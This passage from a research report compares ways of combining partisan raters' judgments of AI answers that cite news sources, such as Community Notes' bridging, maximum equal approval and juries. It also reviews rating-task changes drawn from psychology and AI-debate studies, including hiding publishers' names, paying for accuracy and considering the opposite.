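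Sparse ratings would be a bigger problem in training. In simulations for *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the algorithm suppressed only 1.3% of helpful notes when 2,000 people each rated all 2,000 notes. In larger simulated datasets, it suppressed more than 40%. *Search Arena* has a single vote per pair of answers, which can't show whether people on different sides agree. To use bridging, a developer would have to pay several people to rate the same answers.

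Bridging also gives a small group more power to block a note. In the example above, the note that both sides liked would fall below 0.40 if two of the 30 raters on the smaller side changed their votes, but would stay above it if two raters on the larger side did. People on X have tried to exploit this. A Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark down a note about Jacqueline Kennedy, and the note later lost its "helpful" status, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes*. The timing suggests the campaign worked but doesn't prove it. Developers who assign answers to hired raters are less exposed to such campaigns.

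Partisan patterns in published notes are harder to interpret. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (2025) reports that notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, and argues that raters' bias can't explain the gap. Bridging makes rater bias a less likely explanation, since a note needs some support from both sides. But bridging doesn't affect which posts volunteers choose to write notes about, and *Community Notes* (2025) points out that it can't correct bias by omission. The equivalent problem for AI answers is a relevant study that none of the candidate answers mentions.

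### Maximum equal approval

Community Notes judges each note alone. Stray and colleagues, whose survey of AI answers on 20 divisive issues found high approval for balanced ones, propose a rule for choosing among several answers. The rule first discards any answer if another has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other side. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The rule then picks the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval, which Stray and colleagues call the maximum equal approval answer.

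The first step stops the rule from choosing answers that both sides dislike equally. Grok's ordinary answers had almost no gap on average, but they reached the frontier on only 5% of issues because other answers usually pleased both sides more. The balanced answer reached the frontier on 85% of issues and was the maximum equal approval answer on 12 of the 20 (60%). No other kind of answer was chosen on more than 15% of issues.

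That is a good result for balance, but it comes from comparing only eight kinds of answer. The rule also allows some poor trade-offs. If one answer gets approval of 0.90 from one side and 0.60 from the other, and a second gets 0.61 from both, the second wins, although one side's approval is 0.29 lower and the other's is only 0.01 higher.

Suppose Democrats give the concealed-carry answer that cites CNN an approval score of 0.70 and Republicans give it 0.50, and the scores are reversed for the answer that cites Fox News. A third answer cites both outlets and gets 0.62 from each side. The note term is again calculated with an assumed baseline of 0.2.

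| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Average in a 70–30 pool | Note term | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites CNN | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Cites Fox News | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Cites both | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0 |

In a mostly Democratic pool, a simple average ranks the CNN answer first. Bridging and maximum equal approval score the CNN and Fox answers equally and rank the answer that cites both above them. If that answer scored only 0.58 with each side, bridging would rank it last, because the CNN and Fox answers each average 0.60 across the two sides, but maximum equal approval would still rank it first.

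For countries with many parties, Stray and colleagues suggest defining the sides by how opinions are distributed, though they haven't tested this. A developer who wanted five sides, for example, could use a clustering method that guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least a fifth of the population.

### Separate reward models, worst-off groups and juries

Developers can also train one reward model on Democrats' votes and another on Republicans'. Suppose again that each side favours its own outlet with strength 1. The Democrats' model would score the CNN answer one point higher than the Fox answer, and the Republicans' model would do the opposite. Averaging the two models' scores gives neither outlet a bonus, even if Democrats outnumber Republicans 70–30 in the pool. A single model trained on all the votes in that pool would give CNN a bonus of 0.37 points.

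Separate models show the disagreement, but the developer still has to decide how to combine them. If Republicans favoured Fox with strength 2, averaging the models' scores would give Fox a bonus of half a point, so the side with stronger feelings would win. Giving each user the answer that their own side's model scores highest would send Democrats to CNN and Republicans to Fox.

A worst-off-group rule scores each answer by its approval in the group that likes it least, then picks the answer with the highest score. In the table, the CNN answer and the Fox answer tie at 0.50, and the answer that cites both wins with 0.62. The rule is close to maximum equal approval, and Stray and colleagues found that using it to choose among the answers on the frontier gave similar results in their data.

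Applying this rule to scores from separate reward models is risky because those models learn only differences between answers. Adding five points to every score from the Republicans' model would change none of its predictions, but the Democrats' model would then nearly always give the lower score, so the rule would in effect use only the Democrats' scores. Approval ratings avoid this problem because "strongly disagree" is a fixed point on the scale, though one group may still rate more harshly than another.

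The rule is also less reliable when groups are small. In a group of 30 raters, chance typically shifts the share who approve by up to nine percentage points. Adding more groups makes it more likely that the lowest share is low by chance.

With a jury, the developer chooses which groups should judge a particular question and what share of the seats each group gets. The jurors can be people, or a model can predict how raters from each group would vote. For a question about guns, a twelve-member jury might have six supporters and six opponents of looser carry laws, or it might include some criminologists. If six Democrats and six Republicans chose between the CNN and Fox answers, with the same preferences as before, they would tie about 26% of the time. In the other cases one outlet would win by luck, so a developer would need to average the results of many juries.

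The main difference between a jury and a balanced pool is that a jury's membership can change with the question. This lets a developer give expertise some weight, which none of the other rules does. It also gives the developer more power over the result, since a developer choosing criminologists for a jury can choose ones who share its views.

### When one side is wrong about a fact

The main objection to all these rules is that the answer both sides approve of may not be the most accurate one. Suppose one answer correctly says that research leans against the idea that looser carry laws reduce crime. Opponents of looser laws rate it 0.80 and supporters rate it 0.35. A vague answer says that the question is complicated and experts disagree, and both sides rate it 0.60. Maximum equal approval and the worst-off-group rule both choose the vague answer. Bridging also chooses it, but narrowly,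 because the two sides' average approval is 0.60 for the vague answer and 0.575 for the correct one.

A simple average would choose the correct answer if 70% of the raters were opponents and the vague one if 70% were supporters. Its success would depend on which side was larger, so this example gives little reason to go back to averages.

The same problem occurred with the election notes. When raters disagree about a note, X can leave it unpublished, and most of the notes that de la Fuente and colleagues thought accurate and necessary stayed hidden. An AI system usually has to give some answer, so the need for agreement would more likely make it hedge.

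A clear answer could also win under these rules. One that stated the research finding plainly, explained its limits and cited a source that supporters trust might score 0.75 and 0.62, beating the vague answer with both sides. But the rules can only select from the answers they are given, so developers would have to produce such answers first.

Stray and colleagues reply that people hostile to a claim will check it more carefully, so misleading arguments should lose approval among the people they are aimed against. This would make the winning answer more accurate. They call this a hypothesis. Their study used disputes about values and did not measure whether the answers were accurate.

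In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation* (2024), Martel, Allen and colleagues tested part of this reply on headlines and tweets. In a survey, 2,380 Americans looked through 80 headlines and flagged any they thought were false or misleading. They were most likely to flag false headlines that favoured the other side. The more politically motivated half of the participants flagged almost twice as many headlines as the rest, and 77% of their flags were on false headlines, compared with 61.5% for the rest. The measure of motivation included political knowledge, which could explain the greater accuracy, but the results were similar when the researchers looked only at dislike of the other party.

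They then studied notes from the first months of Birdwatch and had fact-checkers judge 461 of the tweets that contributors had called misleading.

| Tweet flagged as misleading | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| False, favours the other side | 67.1% |
| True, favours the other side | 16.2% |
| False, favours the contributor's own side | 11.8% |
| True, favours the contributor's own side | 4.8% |

Partisans had a political motive for choosing which tweets to flag, but about 81% of their flags on the other side's tweets were correct, compared with about 71% of those on their own side's. The abstract of a later version, *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, adds that politically motivated users supply high-quality ratings without harming the system's results.

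This supports the idea that opponents are good at finding errors, but it is weaker support for giving them a veto. Contributors flagged true tweets from the other side more than three times as often as true tweets from their own. Mistakes like these can cause a correct answer to be rejected under a rule that requires both sides' approval. Martel and colleagues also did not study AI answers, or compare the accuracy of answers chosen by bridging with that of answers chosen by average rating.

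For now, these rules make most sense for questions about values, such as whether states should allow concealed carry. If the question is whether concealed carry laws reduce crime, a developer would do better to check answers against the research first, and use approval only to choose among the accurate ones. Stray and colleagues would object that most real controversies mix facts and values, and that people often disagree about which sources to believe. Those problems make it difficult to check answers for accuracy, but approval can't replace that check.

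### Posts, opinions and cited sources

Community Notes comes closest to applying one of these rules to cited sources. In R Street's data, 87.8% of notes written by people included a link, and Meta's version requires one, according to *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta's submission to the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions. But raters judge the whole note, so its score doesn't show what they thought of the publisher. In *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, Solovev and Pröllochs (2025) compared notes with different links and found that those linking to politically unbiased sources were rated more helpful, though those notes may also have been better written.

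Since late 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes, which human raters still judge through bridging. R Street found that 18.0% of the AI notes appeared publicly, against 8.9% of those by people. Every AI note had at least one link, often to Reuters, the BBC, the Associated Press or a fact-checking site. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a quota that depends partly on how often an AI writer's notes succeed. Developers of these writers therefore have a reason to favour sources that both sides will accept, and training with a reward model might lead an assistant to do the same. Nobody seems to have tested whether developers favour such sources by changing only the publisher's name on a note.

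Stray and colleagues have applied maximum equal approval only to short policy answers, and they did not ask the models to cite sources. To test the rule on sources, they could add versions of each answer that cite CNN, Fox News or both, and see which version the rule selects.

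## Changing the rating task to reduce biased judgments

Developers can change the rating task so that people judge more fairly, for example by hiding publishers' names or paying for correct answers. Balanced pools and bridging instead try to cancel out the bias after people have judged. Psychologists and political scientists have tested many changes to the task on people judging news stories, research or factual claims. Comparing two AI answers with citations is a different task, so we can only infer how well the changes would work there.

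The best change to the task depends on the cause of the biased judgment. Hiding source names helps when a rater reacts to a name such as Fox News, but not when the rater reacts to the conclusion. Paying for accuracy helps when a rater knows the right answer, or could find it with a little effort, but has no incentive to give it. A rater who has in good faith read only one side needs new evidence, which neither change provides.

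### Hiding publishers' names

A developer could label each link "Source 1" or "Source 2" and remove the outlet's name from the quoted passage. The two concealed-carry answers that differ only in citing CNN or Fox would then look identical. Raters would have to vote at random, and a reward model would learn no preference for either outlet from those votes.

Hiding source names removes almost all of the bias caused by the names themselves, but raters can still favour an answer because they like its content. In the Gallup test, hiding the names nearly eliminated the partisan gap in ratings of Fox's articles but left a gap of a full point for articles from *The New York Times*.

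Hiding sources' names might even make raters rely more on the conclusion. In *News media literacy, perceptions of bias, and interpretation of news*, Tully and Vraga interviewed American adults who believed, in general, that news bias has many complex causes. But when they analysed two particular stories, most of them relied on cues about the source. Without those cues, a rater who can't assess the research can judge an answer by little except whether it sounds right.

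Source names can also help raters judge accuracy. Suppose two answers give different figures for the same thing, and exactly one is right. One figure comes from an outlet that gets such figures right 90% of the time, the other from an outlet that gets them right 60% of the time. If the outlets' mistakes are unrelated, a rater who knew both records and chose the first outlet's figure would be right about 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, against 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06), while a rater who couldn't see the names would have to guess.

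The loss from hiding the publisher may be smaller in practice, because a developer could make up for it by hiring more raters. In the crowd study by Allen and colleagues, 12 people who couldn't see the publisher agreed with fact-checkers about as well as 8 who could.

A reward model can still learn to favour or penalise outlets when the developer hides their names from raters. Suppose raters who can't see the names mostly vote against answers that say looser carry laws deter crime, and most of the answers citing Fox say this. If the reward model's input includes the links, it can learn that a Fox link predicts a losing answer, even though no rater penalised Fox. To prevent this, the developer would have to hide the names from the reward model too, and then handle reliability another way, such as limiting searches to outlets with a good record of accuracy.

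A compromise is to collect two votes, one before the names appear and one after. The difference between the votes would show how much the names affect each party's raters. It would probably understate the effect, because some people will stick to their first vote to look consistent.

### Adding a credibility label

A developer could instead give raters more information about reputation, using a label from experts or an algorithm. *What's in a label?* tested a negative label on 390 Americans. They read a political story from an invented outlet with either "Liberal" or "Conservative" in its name and rated the story's credibility from 1 to 5. They then learned to read a set of arrows beside the story, which showed that an algorithm had found it not credible, and rated it again.

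The average rating fell from 3.18 to 2.75, and it fell about as much whether or not the outlet matched the reader's politics. This doesn't show that labels can close a partisan gap, because the match between outlet and reader had made no significant difference to the ratings before the label. Readers also had no prior experience with these outlets. They might well keep trusting Fox or CNN despite the same arrows, much as readers in an earlier experiment discounted Ground News's ratings of headlines that didn't suit them.

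The experiment had no comparison group that rated the story twice without learning what the arrows meant, so some of the drop could come from being asked again straight after reading about a bad score. More than a quarter of participants (107 people) wrongly remembered the label as positive, even though it was the only one on the screen. Raters would probably do worse with six links and six labels.

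Credibility labels also shift the judgment of sources from raters to whoever makes the labels. That could be an improvement if the labels are based on each source's record of errors and corrections, which few raters know. But a reward model trained on the resulting votes would learn the label-maker's mistakes. Balancing the rater pool by party wouldn't cancel them, because raters from both parties would have followed the same labels.

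### Setting the standard before seeing the evidence

A rater who already prefers one answer can choose a standard that favours it. The rater can decide that size and recency matter most if that answer cites one large, recent study, or that the number of studies matters most if it cites ten small ones. An employer can do the same with two job applicants by reading both CVs and then deciding that the job needs whatever the favourite has.

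To prevent this, a developer could show raters only the question at first and ask them to list what would count as good evidence. For a question about concealed carry, a rater might list studies that compare states that changed their laws with similar states that didn't. Raters would then see the two answers and judge them against their own lists. Alternatively, all raters could use one list written in advance, like the rubrics used to score DR Tulu's reports.

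In a stricter version, people judge a study's methods before they know its result, as some participants did in *Of preferences and priors*. Raters of AI answers could, for example, read that researchers had compared crime in 30 states before and after a change in the law, rate that comparison, and only then learn the result.

This works less well on people who know the subject, because a specialist can often guess a study's result from its method, or pick criteria that she knows will favour her side. Vague criteria don't help either. If the only criterion is that an answer should be "balanced", supporters and opponents of looser laws will each apply their own idea of balance, which is one cause of the hostile media effect.

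### Asking separately about support and trust

A rater's overall verdict on an answer depends on both whether the cited passage supports the claim and whether the rater believes the publisher. A Democrat and a Republican could agree that a Fox article says what the answer reports but disagree about whether to believe it. WebGPT's developers used only the overall verdict, but developers could ask raters the two questions separately and train mostly on the answers to the first.

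Raters are probably less biased when they answer narrow questions than broad ones, as Koehler found with scientists judging research reports. But people who like an answer tend to rate everything about it highly. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, for instance, ratings of fairness were only slightly less partisan than ratings of approval.

The label experiment gives an idea of how strongly such ratings are correlated. Its credibility score averaged six ratings of how believable, interesting, accurate, credible, fair and unbiased people found the story. *What's in a label?* reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.75 to 0.83 for these items. Alpha measures how consistent the answers to a set of questions are with each other, but it also rises with the number of questions. With six items, those values imply an average correlation between any two of only about 0.34 to 0.45. So the ratings overlap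 a good deal, but a person's rating of accuracy isn't fully determined by their rating of fairness.

A developer could separate the judgments more thoroughly by giving them to different people. One group would see a sentence and a quoted passage, with no publisher named, and say whether the passage supports the sentence, so distrust of Fox couldn't affect their scores. Another group would rate outlets from a list without seeing any answers, so they couldn't mark Fox down for an unwelcome conclusion about guns. The second group would still rate outlets along party lines, but the developer could decide how much weight to give those ratings, or replace them with fact-checkers' ratings.

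### Requiring a search for evidence

A rater who reads only the two answers can't notice what both have left out. In a study of crowds judging misinformation, Resnick and colleagues tested whether looking beyond the article helps. In one version of the task, people read an article and rated how misleading it was. In a second, they also had to search for corroborating evidence and paste in a link to the best they found. In a third, they picked the best of the links that liberals and conservatives had found in the second version.

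An earlier version of the paper, *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021), compares the average rating of 18 liberals with that of 18 conservatives for each article. The table shows the correlation between the two groups' averages.

| Articles | No research | Own search | Others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Flagged by Facebook, political | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
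| Flagged by Facebook, not political | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Most popular stories from five kinds of news site | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Searching brought the two sides closer on the political articles that Facebook had flagged, where they had disagreed most, but made almost no difference on the popular stories. This may be because every flagged article in the study had a factual claim in its headline or opening, which gave people something definite to look up. If so, searching would help raters more in judging whether carry laws reduce crime than in judging whether an answer is fair to gun owners.

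Conservatives' ratings also moved closer to the journalists'. About six conservatives who had searched could match one journalist, but 18 who had not searched could not. Some of this agreement may come from using the same search engine more than from better judgment, because the journalists also had to search and probably found many of the same pages.

Differences between the participants may also explain part of the gain. More people failed the entry quiz for the search version, which had more complicated instructions, so those who remained could have been more careful already. Resnick and colleagues also point out that their participants rated articles months after publication. A search may find much less about a story published that morning.

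Raters were paid $0.50 per article without research and $1 with it. Matching one journalist cost roughly $4 either way, because panels that did research needed only half as many people. Only panels that did their own research could match three journalists, at a cost of about $16.

Before raters vote on a pair of AI answers, a developer could ask each of them to find one relevant page that neither answer cites. This is the only change to the task so far that could expose an omitted study. But partisans may search partisan sources, as Taber and Lodge's most knowledgeable students did. Showing raters links that people from both sides have already found would reduce that problem. However, all the raters would then see the same evidence and so make some of the same mistakes, which may be why large groups in the third version agreed with journalists less than groups that had searched for themselves.

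### Considering the opposite

Most people already think they are fair, so an instruction to be fair doesn't give them anything to do differently. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued in *Considering the opposite* that bias often comes from failing to think of possibilities that conflict with one's current belief, and that people need prompting to consider them. The researchers ran two experiments with 150 participants, one on how people take in new evidence on social issues and the other on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

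Some participants received explicit instructions to consider the opposite, and others received materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. Both methods corrected bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This is consistent with what Taber and Lodge found when they asked people to set their feelings aside. Language models have also responded poorly to instructions to be unbiased, though the comparison with people may be of limited value.

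Raters who dislike an answer could ask themselves whether they would find the study it cites convincing if it had reached the opposite conclusion. A developer could also show them a second version of the answer, with the same study design but the opposite result. Raters who had called the sample too small in one version would then see that it was the same size in the other.

The method takes little effort to use, and it addresses reactions to conclusions, which hiding names can't. But two fairly small experiments from 1984 don't show that it would still work after hundreds of repetitions, and raters can soon start answering a question without thinking if it appears on every screen. The method could also suppress good judgment by pushing an expert who has reason to doubt a surprising result to treat it the same as an unsurprising one.

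### Paying for accuracy

People sometimes answer factual questions about politics in ways that favor their party. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked national samples of Americans in 2004 and 2008 about figures such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. Because George W. Bush was president, Republicans who underestimated unemployment and Democrats who overestimated it made errors that favored their own party. Without payment, these errors were 11.5 percentage points more common than errors in the other direction. Offering one or two dollars for each correct answer reduced the difference to 6.1 points.

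Another group in the 2008 survey received no money, only a message that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important. The difference was 3.4 points in that group, 3.8 with payment and 9.9 with neither, so the message reduced it about as much as payment did. Taber and Lodge's students stayed biased despite similar appeals, but they were judging the strength of arguments, which nobody could have marked right or wrong. The people in the 2008 survey knew they would see their score at the end.

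Half the participants in 2008 saw questions that mentioned President Bush by name. Payment and the appeal had about half as much effect on these participants, although the reduction could be due to chance. A publisher's name may similarly remind raters which side they are on. If so, payment would work better with the names hidden.

Prior and colleagues also found that payment and appeals had the most effect on people who knew a lot about politics. They were the most biased group until they had an incentive, which made them no more biased than others. People who knew little showed no improvement, presumably because they had no better answer to give. For news headlines, the overall reduction in partisan bias is closer to 30%, mostly because people accept more true stories that suit the other party. A developer would particularly want that correction, because raters who distrust an outlet will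 often reject sound reporting.

Paying people for accuracy has less effect when the material is unfamiliar. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, wrote 20 short statements based on politically sensitive findings from academic journals and altered half of them to contradict the research. In the first of three experiments, unpaid participants accepted 68% of the true statements that suited their politics and 40% of those that didn't. With ten cents at stake on each statement, the figures were 66% and 47%. For true and false statements combined, the partisan difference shrank by about a third.

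Even with the stakes raised to $1.50 gained or lost on each statement, partisan bias fell by only 22%, and partisan errors cost participants an average of $7.20 in lost bonuses. In the third experiment, much of the bias remained even though people could avoid any loss by marking a statement false when they were unsure. Stein and colleagues conclude that most of these people sincerely believed their answers.

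One would expect this if much of the disagreement between partisans comes from honest differences in belief. AI answers often report research or recent events that are new to raters, so the smaller effects on unfamiliar statements are probably the better guide to effects on ratings of AI answers.

Payment also requires a known right answer, which most preference comparisons lack. A developer could mix in a few comparisons where one answer contains a proven error, and pay raters a bonus for catching it. If raters couldn't recognise these tests, they would have a reason to be careful throughout. But tests on contested topics are hard to write, and raters may just learn what the developer believes. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their participants might have given the answers they thought social scientists would accept.

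Paying raters for agreeing with one another would avoid the need for a right answer, but it would be worse. In a pool of 70 Democrats and 30 Republicans who vote with their parties, a Republican who switched sides would match a randomly chosen colleague about 70% of the time instead of 30%. The bonus would reward the minority for imitating the majority, and the disagreement that bridging relies on would disappear from the data.

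### Media-literacy messages

A short lesson about news bias is very easy to add to raters' training. *Media Literacy Messages and Hostile Media Perceptions* (Vraga and Tully, 2015) tested a brief public service announcement shown before a political programme. The announcement changed only the ratings of conservatives, who thought better of a neutral or conservative host after seeing it and worse of a liberal one.

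The higher ratings of the neutral host are the desired effect of such a message, since they mean less hostility toward neutral coverage. But conservatives who watched the announcement also showed a wider gap between their opinions of conservative and liberal hosts. They seem to have applied the lesson about bias more readily to the other side than to their own. If raters did the same, a training video could reduce complaints about balanced answers but also lead raters to penalize answers more for citing outlets they dislike.

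Messages may affect what people choose to read more than how they judge it. *Engaging with the other side*, by Vraga and Tully, tested four video messages on a simulated news site a week before the 2016 US presidential election. Without a message, Republicans favoured news from their own side more than Democrats did. Three of the videos reduced that difference enough that it was no longer significant, but none changed how much either party avoided the other side's news. A message might therefore affect which links some raters open, but the evidence that it improves their judgments is weak.

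### Two AI models arguing opposite sides

A language model could do some of the checking that raters don't have time for. But the model might mislead them, so some researchers have a second model argue against the first. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as a claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

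In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the human judge could question either copy. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time. The table shows how often judges were right before and after the arguments.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
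|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised average accuracy but didn't narrow the gap between mainstream and sceptical judges. Both groups improved by about seven points, and the difference between them was 2.2 points before debate and 2.1 after. Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat the single adviser by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics. The margin was larger among mainstream judges because the single adviser had misled them more. When it argued against a correct answer, only 39.5% of their judgments stayed correct, compared with 60.9% of the sceptics' judgments.

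Accuracy figures also can't show whether the two groups came to agree, which a developer worried about partisan votes needs to know. Two groups that are each right 70% of the time could be wrong about the same claims and never disagree, or wrong about different claims and disagree on 60% of all claims. The study sorted people by their beliefs about COVID-19, not by party. Every participant also had help from an AI system, so some of the seven-point gain could have come from thinking about the claims a second time.

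When answers cite sources, two models could each defend one answer and look for faults in the other answer's sources. One might point out that a Fox article describes a study correctly, and the other that the study has since been withdrawn. Raters would then have reasons to judge the article by more than its publisher's name, though they would still have to decide which model to believe.

Developers could also replace the human judges with AI models. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges with invented human backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a problem with weaker models, as its title indicates. Its AI judges received a prior belief, with permission to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that doesn't revise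 its belief when it should would be a poor substitute for partisan people who can be persuaded by good reasons.

### Fitting the changes into paid work

Most of these changes take time. Debates in the COVID-19 study lasted about 11 minutes per claim, roughly as long as WebGPT's raters needed for a whole comparison. A developer could limit the slower methods to contested topics. If one comparison in twenty is on such a topic and takes four times as long as usual, total rating time rises by only 15%.

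Several of these changes can be combined. For the concealed-carry question, raters could first say what good evidence would look like, then judge the quoted passages with the publishers' names hidden, and then search for a page that neither answer cites. They would see the names only after a first vote. The combined effect may be smaller than the sum of the published effects, because a rater who has searched for evidence may have little bias left for the other steps to remove. Hiding names, asking separate questions and requiring a search seem the best steps to try first, since they change what raters know or do and don't depend on raters trying harder.

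| Change | Main target | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide publishers' names | Reactions to outlets | Partisan gap over Fox articles nearly vanished, but a gap over the *Times* remained | Removes real information about reliability |
| Add credibility labels | Ignorance of an outlet's record | Negative label lowered trust by 0.43 points on a five-point scale, whatever the reader's side | Tested on invented outlets with no partisan gap to close |
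| Set criteria first | Standards chosen to suit a conclusion | Indirect: people can't favour results they haven't seen | Experts can guess results, and vague criteria don't help |
| Rate support and trust separately | Distrust of a source affecting other judgments | Indirect: scientists showed less bias on specific questions | Ratings by the same person tend to move together |
| Require a search | One-sided or missing evidence | Left–right correlation on flagged political articles rose from 0.69 to 0.81 | Slower, and perhaps weaker on breaking news |
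| Consider the opposite | Reactions to conclusions | Beat instructions to be fair in two experiments | Old, small studies, and may suppress useful expertise |
| Pay for accuracy | Careless or party-pleasing answers | Bias roughly halved on economic facts, but fell by only a fifth to a third on unfamiliar claims | Needs a known right answer |
| Appeal for accuracy | Careless or party-pleasing answers | Worked about as well as payment on economic facts | Did little for judgments of arguments |
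| Media-literacy message | Hostile views of neutral coverage | Changed only conservatives' ratings | Also lowered their ratings of a liberal host |
| Debate between AI models | Errors that raters can't find alone | Accuracy rose by about seven points in both groups | Did not narrow the gap between groups |
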